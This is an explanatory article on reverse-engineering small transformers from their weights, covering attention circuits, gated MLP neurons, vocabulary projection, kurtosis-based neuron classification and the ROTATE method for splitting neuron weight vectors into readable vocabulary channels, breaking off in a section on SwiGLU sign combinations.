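# Reverse-engineering small transformers from their weights and from their attention heads: gated neurons, token features and previous-token heads

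## What a small transformer computes and two ways to reverse-engineer it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes a stretch of text and scores every possible next piece of text. Its weights, the numbers inside it, come from training rather than from a programmer, so the people who build a model do not know what steps it takes to compute the scores. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a programmer trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

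A researcher can start to reverse-engineer a small transformer by choosing a weight and asking what it encodes, or by noticing something the model does and looking for the weights that produce it. Both approaches rely on the same account of what a transformer computes.

### One token's path through the model

Suppose a model has to continue the words "keep it in". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models discussed here are decoder-only, so the computation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones. The model therefore predicts the next word at the last position, which holds "in".

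An embedding matrix, W_E, contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "in" becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running vector, one per position, that every layer reads from and adds to. In the one-layer model that Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained for *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and the stream has 256 dimensions. Streams in large models have tens of thousands of dimensions. The model also needs information about the order of the tokens. Turner and colleagues add a fixed vector for each position to the embedding, while other designs introduce position inside the attention step.

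Each layer of a standard transformer has two parts, an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Both "read" the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "write" to it by adding a vector. Neither overwrites what is already there, so a later component can remove something only by adding its negative.

At the end an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, the logits are a sum too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. For a one-layer model:

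logits = W_U · (token embedding) + W_U · (output of each attention head, summed) + W_U · (MLP output)

A researcher can therefore measure how much each part contributed to the score of "mind". The first term is the direct path, the product W_U W_E applied to the current token. It uses no other token, so it can at most capture which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

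Normalization complicates reading the weights, because most models rescale the stream before each block uses it. Ferrando and colleagues explain that if we treat the scale as a constant, the rescaling becomes a linear step that we can fold into the next weight matrix. But the scale changes from input to input, so weights read this way are correct only up to a varying factor. Turner and colleagues avoided the issue by training their model without normalization.

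### Attention: where a head looks and what it copies

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own four matrices. At position i, a head adds this vector to the stream:

Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j, summed over all positions j up to i

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, and A_ij is the attention weight, the share of the head's attention that position i gives to position j. The head computes these shares as

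A_ij = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d_head)

W_Q turns the current position's vector into a query, W_K turns each candidate's vector into a key, and the dot product of the two measures how well they match. Softmax then turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one. For the copying, W_V reduces the attended vector to d_head numbers (64 in the model of Turner and colleagues), and W_O expands the result back to the width of the stream.

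Programmers keep the four matrices separate because this takes less computation, but Elhage and colleagues pointed out that only two products matter for understanding the head. The QK circuit, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what the head copies from there and how it writes it. The two circuits are separable. If the attention weights are recorded during a run and held fixed, everything else the head does is linear.

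In the first layer, the stream contains little besides token embeddings, so we can write out both circuits as tables with a row and a column for every token. The table W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives the attention score from "in" to "keep". The table W_U W_OV W_E gives how much attending to "keep" changes the logit of "mind". Elhage and colleagues call a pattern like "keep … in mind" a skip-trigram.

The split also explains a class of mistakes. Suppose the same head handles "keep … at bay". Then both "in" and "at" must attend to "keep", and attending to "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit's output doesn't depend on the attending token, so the head also raises the wrong continuations "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The error remains unless other parts of the model correct it.

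Some heads attend by position more than by content. A previous-token head puts most of its attention on the position just before the current one, regardless of which token is there.

### Gated MLP layers

The MLP processes each position separately. In the original transformer it computes W_out ReLU(W_in x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each output of the ReLU is the activation of one neuron. A neuron in this design has two weight vectors, one that reads from the stream and one that it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation.

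Most recent models use a gated linear unit (GLU) in place of this. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several versions of the idea in transformers. The layer computes

W_out (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and σ is the gate function. It is easier to see what happens one neuron at a time, which is how Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present it in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons. Each neuron adds to the stream the vector

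σ(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

A gated neuron therefore has a gate vector and an in vector that both read from the stream, and an out vector that writes to it. The neuron multiplies the two readings together. A ReLU neuron can only push the stream along its out vector or leave it unchanged, whereas a gated neuron can push in either direction, because the in vector's reading can be negative.

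The two common forms differ only in σ. SwiGLU uses Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), and GeGLU uses GELU(z) = z Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Like ReLU, both functions are near zero for very negative z and near z for large positive z, but they are smooth. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), and Google's Gemma models use GeGLU. Many authors write W_up for W_in and W_down for W_out.

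The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep his comparisons fair. He did not explain why gating helps and credited "divine benevolence". Anyone interpreting these neurons therefore lacks a theory of what the second reading is for.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature, roughly, is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is Python code". Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, admits that the notion is fuzzy. The usual working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that a later component can detect it with a dot product. The simplest case is a token-level feature, a direction whose meaning is a particular token or small set of tokens, which may be the current token, an earlier one or the one about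 to come. A circuit is the subset of weights and nonlinear steps that computes some features from earlier ones. (The "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" are circuits in a narrower sense, since each is a single matrix product inside one head.)

Components communicate only through the residual stream, and they read from it and write to it linearly, so we can calculate how strongly any component directly affects any later one. If an early neuron writes along w_out and a later neuron reads along w_in, the strength of the direct connection between them is the dot product w_in · w_out. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual weight, because it is computed by multiplying the matrices between the two units and isn't stored in the model's files. It covers only the direct route. Any effect that passes through another neuron on the way goes through a nonlinear function, so it can't be calculated by multiplying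 weights alone.

Researchers call it composition when one component uses the output of an earlier one. An important example is the induction head, which relies on an earlier previous-token head to continue repeated sequences.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes a transformer's computation harder to read. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions have to overlap. This works tolerably well as long as few features are active at once. Even in the tiny model of Turner and colleagues, at most 256 directions in the 256-dimensional stream can be at right angles to one another, while the vocabulary alone has 4,096 tokens. Deeper models are more crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a typical 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers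 contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Overlap affects weights as well as activations. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) argues that even someone who had found exactly the right features would see spurious connections among them, because every connection passes through the same narrow stream. These spurious connections are called interference weights, and they are virtual weights that either do nothing for the model's predictions or make them worse.

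Three tools recur in this work. Ablation means removing or replacing part of a model, such as by setting a neuron's activation to zero, and measuring what changes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder is similar, but it approximates a whole MLP layer by learning to predict the layer's output from its input. This difference matters for reading weights because a transcoder's features have their own input and output vectors, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes how to use them to trace circuits through an MLP.

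### Bottom-up reading and top-down tracing

In bottom-up reading, a researcher starts from the weights and tries to work out what they encode, without a particular behaviour in mind. For example, the researcher might compare a gated neuron's three vectors with the embedding and unembedding of every token. If the gate and in vectors line up with the embedding of "New", and the out vector raises the logit of "York", the researcher has a hypothesis about the neuron before running the model on any text. The researcher must first choose which units to describe (neurons, heads or the features of a transcoder) and a vocabulary for describing them. Because weights, unlike activations, do not change with the input, researchers hope the description will hold in every context.

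The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own, because we could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get the same model. We can therefore interpret a weight vector only after multiplying it through to something whose meaning we already know, and tokens are the obvious candidate.

Top-down tracing starts from an observed behaviour or attention pattern and works back to the weights that produce it. For example, a researcher who sees that a head attends to the previous position on almost any text might ask which part of its QK circuit causes this, what its OV circuit copies, and which later components use the result. The researcher starts with the behaviour, a set of texts on which it occurs and some way to measure it, and hopes to find a small group of components that accounts for it. This avoids a lot of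 work because parts of the model that don't affect the behaviour can stay unexplained, but the explanation may hold only on the texts used to find it.

Other papers use the labels "bottom-up" and "top-down" quite differently. *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper on reading and controlling a model's internal representations, calls all of mechanistic interpretability "bottom-up" and reserves "top-down" for the study of whole representations. *UniCog* (2026) follows that usage, under which tracing a previous-token head would count as bottom-up work. It would also be bottom-up in Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which uses the term for isolating a circuit and then interpreting it, and "top-down" for proposing an algorithm and then trying to match it to the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey,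 Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction, without relying on the labels, between finding the roles of given components and finding components for given roles.

These disagreements are mostly about terminology, but some of the warnings raised in them apply whichever terms are used. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that starting from the parts doesn't free a researcher from assumptions, because a person still decides which parts to study, at what level of detail, and what the results mean. Starting from a hypothesis about what the model does is also risky, since different mechanisms can produce the same observation. Sun and Toneva add, citing Méloux and colleagues, that neither of the approaches they describe has a unique answer, because several circuits can fit one algorithm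 and vice versa.

### Why start with small models

In a one-layer model, a neuron's input comes from the current token, its position, or tokens that a head has attended to, and its output goes straight to the logits. The neuron can therefore be interpreted in terms of tokens and positions, without first deciphering unknown intermediate features. A second layer complicates this because its heads and neurons also receive the first layer's output. However, studying what previous-token heads do for later heads requires at least two layers, since one head can use another's output only if it is in a later layer.

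Near-exhaustive measurement is also feasible in a small model. Turner and colleagues wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between the tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits of their 2.9-million-parameter model. They could then estimate each one's effect on the model's output over about 537 million tokens of text. Measuring how much removing each weight changes the model's prediction error still took too much computation to do in full, so they sampled. This approach is infeasible for large models. A dictionary of ten million features has a hundred trillion possible pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that billions of features may eventually be necessary.

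Even a small model is hard to understand when its computation is written out in full. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the expanded OV table of a single head has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of one-layer attention-only models to understanding a giant linear regression, where the procedure is fully known but too large for anyone to hold in mind.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large models. Vilas and colleagues complain that most researchers who study toy models assume, without guarantees, that their methods will scale. Attention-only models leave out the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Deeper models also have many more routes by which one component can influence another, and Sun and Toneva cite findings that larger models use more components for the same task even when the algorithm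 stays the same. However, Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many induction heads, built on previous-token heads in much the same way as in their two-layer models. It is probably safest to expect particular mechanisms to reappear in large models more often than complete explanations do.

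## Reading a single weight vector as a list of tokens

The simplest bottom-up method is to translate a single weight vector, such as the out vector of one neuron, into tokens. This method, called vocabulary projection, multiplies the vector by the embedding or unembedding matrix to give every token a score. The researcher then sorts the tokens by score and looks for a pattern at the top and bottom of the list.

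### Which matrix to use

The right matrix depends on whether the vector reads from the stream, as gate and in vectors do, or writes to it, as out vectors do. A token enters the stream as its embedding, so the dot product of a reading vector r with each embedding tells us how strongly each token would drive the reading. The effect of a writing vector on the logits goes through the unembedding matrix. For a reading vector r and a writing vector w, the scores are therefore

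scores of r = W_Eᵀ r

scores of w = W_U w

Here is the calculation for a made-up model with four tokens and a two-dimensional stream:

| Token | Token vector | Score from (2, −1) | Score from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Tuesday | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.7 | 1 |
| red | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| blue | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.7 | 1 |

The vector (2, −1) scores both weekdays well above both colours, so we can read it as a weekday vector. The vector (1, 1) gives every token the same score, so the list has no top tokens to read. It may still be meaningful, because it is the sum of (1, 0), the vector for Monday, and (0, 1), the vector for red, and a model might use it to respond to both weekdays and colours. Many real neurons are mixtures of this kind.

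The example uses the same token vectors for reading and writing. Some real models, including GPT-2 and Google's Gemma models, also do this by tying their embeddings, so that W_U is the transpose of W_E. The same projection then works for both kinds of vector, but a high score for "Monday" could refer to either the current token or the next one. In models with separate matrices, such as Llama-3.1-8B, the two projections can give different lists.

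### Folding in the normalization

These formulas assume that a neuron's input is the stream itself, but most models normalize the stream first. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides the result by its root mean square, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. *further comments*, a note in the documentation of the TransformerLens software library, shows that all of these operations except the division are linear, so we can move them into the neighbouring weights.

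Write x̂ for the stream vector after the subtraction and division, g for the learned weights and b for the learned bias. A neuron with reading vector r then computes

r · (g ⊙ x̂ + b) = (g ⊙ r) · x̂ + r · b

The second term is the same for every input, so it can be added to the neuron's bias. The vector to project is therefore g ⊙ r rather than r. The model normalizes again just before the unembedding, so an out vector's scores are W_U (g ⊙ w), where g comes from this last normalization. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean or add a bias, so only the multiplication by g has to be folded in. The `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module in TransformerLens has functions for both cases.

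The same module also subtracts the average token's unembedding vector from every row of W_U. This shifts all logits equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, but it keeps researchers from mistaking a uniform shift for an effect on predictions. In the toy model the average is (0.5, 0.5), and after the subtraction (1, 1) scores zero on every token, so a last-layer neuron that wrote that vector would not favour any token over another.

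We can't fold in the division, because the divisor depends on the input. At any one position it scales every logit equally, so it doesn't reorder the token list of an out vector. Token lists for reading vectors in the first layer are less reliable, because each token has its own scale, and a token with an unusually long embedding gets a higher raw score than the neuron would compute for it. Using cosine similarity instead of the dot product removes much of this distortion. *further comments* advises treating the scale as a constant in most cases, but reconsidering when the circuit being studied makes up a large fraction of the stream's length.

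### Why the first and last layers are easiest

A reading vector in the first layer acts almost directly on the token embeddings, which have been mixed only with position information and the output of the first attention block. An out vector in the last layer goes straight to the unembedding. Both are true of every neuron in a one-layer model, but neither is true in the middle of a deep model, where a reading vector may respond to a direction that an earlier layer wrote and no embedding uses, and an out vector may mainly affect later neurons.

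Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found many neurons near the input that can be read this way. They compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in every model. The most common type was the unigram neuron, which fires roughly when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Most of these were in the first two layers. Often several unigram neurons respond to the same word but respond differently to its spellings, such as with or without a capital. Gurnee and colleagues think the model uses them to build an "extended" embedding that contains more about each token than W_E does. If so, later layers may read the extended embedding, which would be one reason why W_E becomes a worse dictionary further in.

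Projection nevertheless works in middle layers more often than one might expect. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's unembedding to the whole residual stream after each layer, not just the last, a technique called the logit lens. Very early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right general kind, and the predictions then approached the final one. For instance, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", one intermediate prediction was "oreceptor", and the final one was "oregressive".

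This is not guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its stream at every layer and still compute the same function, and then the unembedding would give meaningful tokens only at the end. *interpreting GPT* offers two reasons why trained models mostly keep the same directions across layers. Each layer adds to the stream, so leaving existing directions alone is easiest to learn, and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over one large change.

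When the raw projection fails, researchers can use a tuned lens, which is a learned linear map for each layer that translates the residual stream before the unembedding. Training makes the distribution decoded at each layer as close as possible to the model's final one (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2025). Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, needed such a lens even for models built to be readable, because the raw projection of what their units wrote was unreadable in the middle of the network. Only about half of the MLP units decoded to a vocabulary category, although most of them responded selectively to something. Training a lens also requires running the model on text, which is a drawback for bottom-up work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that decoding a layer with the logit lens doesn't test whether the decoded tokens play any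 part in the computation, and this is also true of a tuned lens.

### From hidden states to weights

The logit lens reads activations. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied the same projection to the out vectors of individual neurons. Suppose a neuron with activation m adds m·w to the stream, and we apply the unembedding at that point. Before softmax rescales the probabilities to add up to one, the neuron has multiplied that of each token t by

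exp(m · (u_t · w))

where u_t is the token's row of W_U. The score u_t · w depends only on the weights. The activation m depends on the input but is the same for all tokens. A different text can therefore change how strongly the neuron pushes, and a negative activation reverses the push, but the list itself stays the same. It follows that a neuron with a high score for some token may still contribute little to that token's logit in practice, if its activation is usually small.

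Geva and colleagues then checked whether the lists mean anything to people. They took ten random out vectors per layer from GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, and asked graduate students to look for patterns covering at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. The top tokens for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". In GPT-2 the students assigned 37% of the tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors, and in WikiLM 55.1% compared with 22.7%. The random vectors are a necessary baseline because people evidently find patterns in meaningless lists too. The task was hard, so the figures are probably underestimates.

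Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the method to all of a transformer's weight matrices in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. They projected reading vectors as well as writing vectors, and turned the QK and OV circuits at any layer into tables of token pairs. As a check, they fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge film reviews and projected the change in its weights, which gave words expressing opinions about films.

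Rewriting a neuron's reading exactly as a sum over token scores requires an inverse of the embedding matrix (or a pseudo-inverse, since the matrix isn't square). Dar and colleagues instead use the plain dot products W_Eᵀ r, where r is the neuron's reading vector. People read only the top of a sorted list of 50,000 tokens, and they found that the top entries of the pseudo-inverse version represent the whole vector badly, while the top entries of the plain version do a decent job in GPT-2 medium. They also ignore LayerNorm, on the grounds that it changes only the size of an update and not its direction. That isn't quite right, since LayerNorm's learned weights g stretch some coordinates more than others, and it is better to fold them in.

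### The " an" neuron

In one early case, researchers found a neuron through the model's behaviour and then discovered that its out vector was readable too. English uses "an" before a vowel sound, but GPT-2 produces one token at a time, so it predicts the article before the noun. In early 2023, they wrote a prompt about picking an apple, for which GPT-2 Large gave the token " an" (the space is part of the token) a probability of 64%. Replacing the apple with a lemon made " a" the top prediction.

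They then used activation patching. They ran the lemon prompt, replaced one component's activation with its value from the apple prompt, and measured how much of the original preference for " an" over " a" came back. Patching the whole MLP of layer 31 recovered 49% of it. Patching only neuron 892 in that layer recovered 50%, so the rest of the layer didn't add to the recovery.

The neuron's out vector had a higher dot product with " an" than with any other token, and no other neuron in the model had a higher dot product with " an". On about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model predicted " an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, and at the highest activations " an" was always the top prediction.

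Searching in the opposite direction, from weights to behaviour, was less reliable. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 stood out for " though", but its activation tracked predictions of " though" poorly because it also promoted " however". The researchers then required a neuron and a token to be each other's clear best match. In the five highest-scoring pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with predictions of the token, but these were the cleanest cases among more than 180,000 neurons.

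### Kurtosis as a sign of a single concept

To find readable vectors without looking through thousands of lists, researchers use kurtosis, a statistic that measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values. If z_t is the score of token t, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, then

Kurt(z) = average over t of ((z_t − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis zero for a normal distribution. A vector that raises 10 tokens out of 10,000 by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged has a kurtosis of about 995. One that raises half of the vocabulary by the same amount has a kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. The measure is therefore high for vectors with a strong effect on a small set of tokens. It would fail in the four-token model, because weekdays are half of that vocabulary and the weekday vector scores about −1.95.

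Gurnee and colleagues classified out vectors by kurtosis and skewness, which measures whether the extreme values are mostly high or mostly low. Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skewness because they raise a small set of related tokens. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skewness. Partition neurons, such as one that raises tokens beginning with a space and lowers the rest, stand out by their variance instead. In five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons became more common after about the midpoint, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. This pattern could have been an artifact of GPT-2's tied embeddings, but models from the Pythia family gave largely the same result. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) also picked most of its case studies by high kurtosis, and those neurons were also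 in the last layers.

Reading a neuron's output weight vector alone can also mislead us about when the neuron fires. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons, which lower the logits of a set of tokens such as year numbers, fire far more often when the next token does belong to that set. From the output vector alone, we might expect a neuron that suppresses years to fire when a year is out of place. They guess that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but uncertain.

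### Splitting one vector into several readable ones

Most neurons are harder to read this way. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) proposes that a neuron with low kurtosis may still be a mixture of directions with high kurtosis, and introduces a method, ROTATE, to find those directions. The paper starts from neurons that earlier work had identified as promoting a single concept. The median neuron in this set had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B. In another OLMo model, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, so the high kurtosis is learned.

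Given a weight vector w, ROTATE searches for a vector v of the same length whose token scores have high kurtosis, but which still points in a similar direction to w. It minimizes the loss

L = −λ · log(1 + Kurt(W_U v)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards high kurtosis. The second penalizes moving away from w, since otherwise the search could find a direction with very high kurtosis that is unrelated to the neuron. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each resulting v is called a "vocabulary channel".

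To keep the length fixed, the method obtains v as a reflection of w:

v = R w, where R = I − 2 h hᵀ / ‖h‖²

R is a Householder matrix, which reflects a vector in the plane perpendicular to h. The optimizer adjusts only h, which has one entry per dimension of the stream, rather than a full rotation matrix. Despite the method's name, a single reflection isn't a rotation, but it can map a vector to any other vector of the same length. This fits the finding that combining two reflections into a true rotation made virtually no difference.

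The unreadable vector (1, 1) from the toy model shows what a reflection can achieve. With h = (−0.41, 1) it becomes (1.41, 0), which scores Monday 1.41, Tuesday 1.27, red 0 and blue 0.14. Another reflection gives (0, 1.41), which favours the colours in the same way. The original list showed nothing, but these two read as weekdays and colours. (With only four tokens this illustrates the geometry and not the kurtosis search.)

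After finding one channel, ROTATE masks the tokens whose scores lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, leaving them out of the kurtosis calculation in later rounds. This forces the next search toward a different channel. ROTATE also masks known "glitch tokens" from the start. The model hardly saw these tokens in training, and their extreme embeddings would otherwise attract the search.

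Masking was necessary because the unmasked runs kept returning to the same direction. In 20 rounds on a sample of gate vectors, the channels accounted for 78% of the vector's length with masking and 19% without it. Subtracting each channel from the weight vector before looking for the next, a standard alternative, worked less well than masking. Four runs from different random starting points gave mostly the same channels in a different order, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs.

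In the main experiments, Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 rounds per vector. For one gate vector in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the channels included "ride, Ride, riding", "platform, Platform, platforms" and "school, School". The last of these reduces the reading. Processing every neuron in one layer of that model took about 3.8 hours on a single GPU.

### How well the channels describe their neurons

In their main experiments, Avrahamy and colleagues studied 100 random neurons from each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They projected each neuron's gate vector (the input side) and out vector (the output side) through W_U. Projecting gate vectors this way is straightforward in Gemma because its embeddings are tied. In Llama, they chose layers 18 and 22, which should suit the method because the residual stream there is closest to the unembedding's directions.

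A language model first wrote a short description of each channel from a prompt containing the channel's top 50 tokens and some texts on which the channel was strongly active. Writing the descriptions therefore requires text, unlike the search for channels.

The researchers then ran two tests on gate vectors. For faithfulness, a language model wrote 40 sentences that matched a channel's description and 40 unrelated ones, and the channel passed if the neuron's average peak activation was significantly higher on the matching sentences. For completeness, the researchers took texts that strongly activate the neuron and found the channel that best aligned with each. A language model judge then tried to pick that channel's description out of five, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly.

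Avrahamy and colleagues compared ROTATE with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. For each neuron, they took the 15 autoencoder features that best aligned with its gate vector. They either took existing descriptions of these features from Neuronpedia, an online database, or produced descriptions with the same procedure they used for ROTATE.

| Test and method | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
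|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness: SAE, Neuronpedia descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness: SAE, same description procedure | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness: random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness: ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness: SAE, Neuronpedia descriptions | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
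| Completeness: SAE, same description procedure | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Completeness: random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE scored highest in every comparison. Its margin over the autoencoder features with the same description procedure is the most informative, because only the directions differ. However, these autoencoders were trained to describe the whole stream, not single neurons, so this comparison used them for a task they weren't designed for. Between 29% and 54% of ROTATE's channels failed the faithfulness test. A failure could mean that the channel is spurious or that its description is poor, and the test can't distinguish the two. A pass isn't conclusive either, because the random baseline passed 17% to 25% of the time.

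A sweep over more layers gave mixed results on the effect of depth. In Llama, faithfulness fell from 0.71 in layer 18 to about 0.50 in layers 4 and 8, so earlier layers were harder. In Gemma, it stayed between 0.43 and 0.47 from layer 2 to layer 24, and layer 24, near the end of the model, had the lowest score on both tests.

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed individual channels from the weights. On the input side, they took the 1,000 texts that most activated a neuron, assigned each to the channel that best aligned with it, and then subtracted one channel's direction from the gate vector. The neuron's activation dropped towards zero on texts assigned to that channel and barely changed on the others. The drop is partly expected, because the subtraction removes the same alignment that was used to assign the texts. The small change on the other texts is better evidence, because it suggests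 that the channels don't interfere with one another much.

For out vectors they used Patchscopes, a technique that puts an internal vector in place of a token in a prompt and has the model generate text from it. The prompt contained examples of repeated words, to make the model more likely to output words for whatever the vector encoded. Removing a channel reduced the frequency of that channel's tokens in the output by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average, with a very wide spread. These results indicate that the channels are separable parts of what the vector encodes, but they don't measure what the neuron contributes when the model processes ordinary text.

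Finally, they merged the channel descriptions of each neuron's gate and in vectors into one description of the whole neuron (the next section explains how the two vectors combine). They compared these descriptions with two other kinds on 150 neurons from three layers of Llama. MaxAct++ uses texts that strongly activate the neuron and a multi-stage selection process, while MaxAct+VocabProj combines such texts with the top tokens of the raw projection. For each activating text, a language model judged which description explained it better.

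ROTATE's descriptions won in nearly all settings. Against MaxAct++ they won 63% to 69% of comparisons on texts that activated the neuron moderately (ranked 100 to 500). Against MaxAct+VocabProj they were roughly level on the top 100 texts and did better on lower-ranked ones. That makes sense, since a description based on the most extreme texts will tend to miss what the neuron does at other times. But the judge's instructions probably helped too, because they said to prefer a description if any one of its themes fitted the text and not to penalize the other themes, which favours long lists. In one comparison that ROTATE lost, the text was about the English prose poem. MaxAct++ described the neuron as "references to poetic forms, styles, or innovation", while ROTATE's description listed code snippets, word fragments, Slavic text and coupons.

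### Where token lists fall short

Avrahamy and colleagues also tried a much simpler way to split a neuron, on 20 neurons in Gemma. It takes the 50 highest tokens of the raw projection as the first channel, masks them, takes the next 50, and so on. This achieved a faithfulness of 0.10 and a completeness of 4%, no better than chance on either test. These averages include many later lists, so they don't show that the first list is bad, but they suggest that tokens further down the ranking don't reveal the neuron's other functions. FastICA, a standard statistical method that also maximizes kurtosis, was applied to the token embeddings most similar to each neuron's vector and reached only 0.25 and 18%.

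For 20 gate neurons in Gemma, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the raw projection, which helps to explain the failure. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. A researcher who read only the raw list would have no reason to think these tokens mattered. The raw list also provides no evidence for the channels, so that evidence has to come from the behavioural tests.

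Some neurons have no useful token list. ROTATE finds only directions that line up with the vocabulary, so it misses components that deal with position or confidence. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium whose weights are among the largest in the model, yet whose token scores vary less than those of any other neuron. When they raised its activation, the final normalization divided the stream by a larger number and the logits moved closer together. This made the predictions less certain while mostly preserving their order. Vocabulary projection doesn't reveal this effect because it depends on the division, which we can't fold into the weights.

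## How the three weight vectors of a gated neuron work together

For a ReLU neuron, we can use the out vector's token list to see which tokens the neuron promotes whenever it fires. A gated neuron with the same out vector might promote those tokens in one text and suppress them in another, because its activation, σ(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x), can be positive or negative. To predict what the neuron does, we also need to know what the gate and in vectors respond to and how their dot products with x combine.

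### Four combinations of signs

Here are the four possible combinations for a SwiGLU neuron, with made-up readings:

| Gate reading | In reading | Swish of the gate reading | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | adds the out vector strongly |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | subtracts it strongly |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | subtracts it weakly |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | adds it weakly |

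The weak effects exist only because Swish dips below zero for negative inputs. Its lowest value is about −0.28, at a gate reading of about −1.28, and it rises back towards zero as the reading becomes more negative. GELU has a shallower dip, to about −0.17. Interpretability researchers have often ignored the dip and treated both functions as ReLU. But the gate's output is multiplied by the in reading, which is unbounded, so a neuron with a slightly negative gate can still have a noticeable activation.

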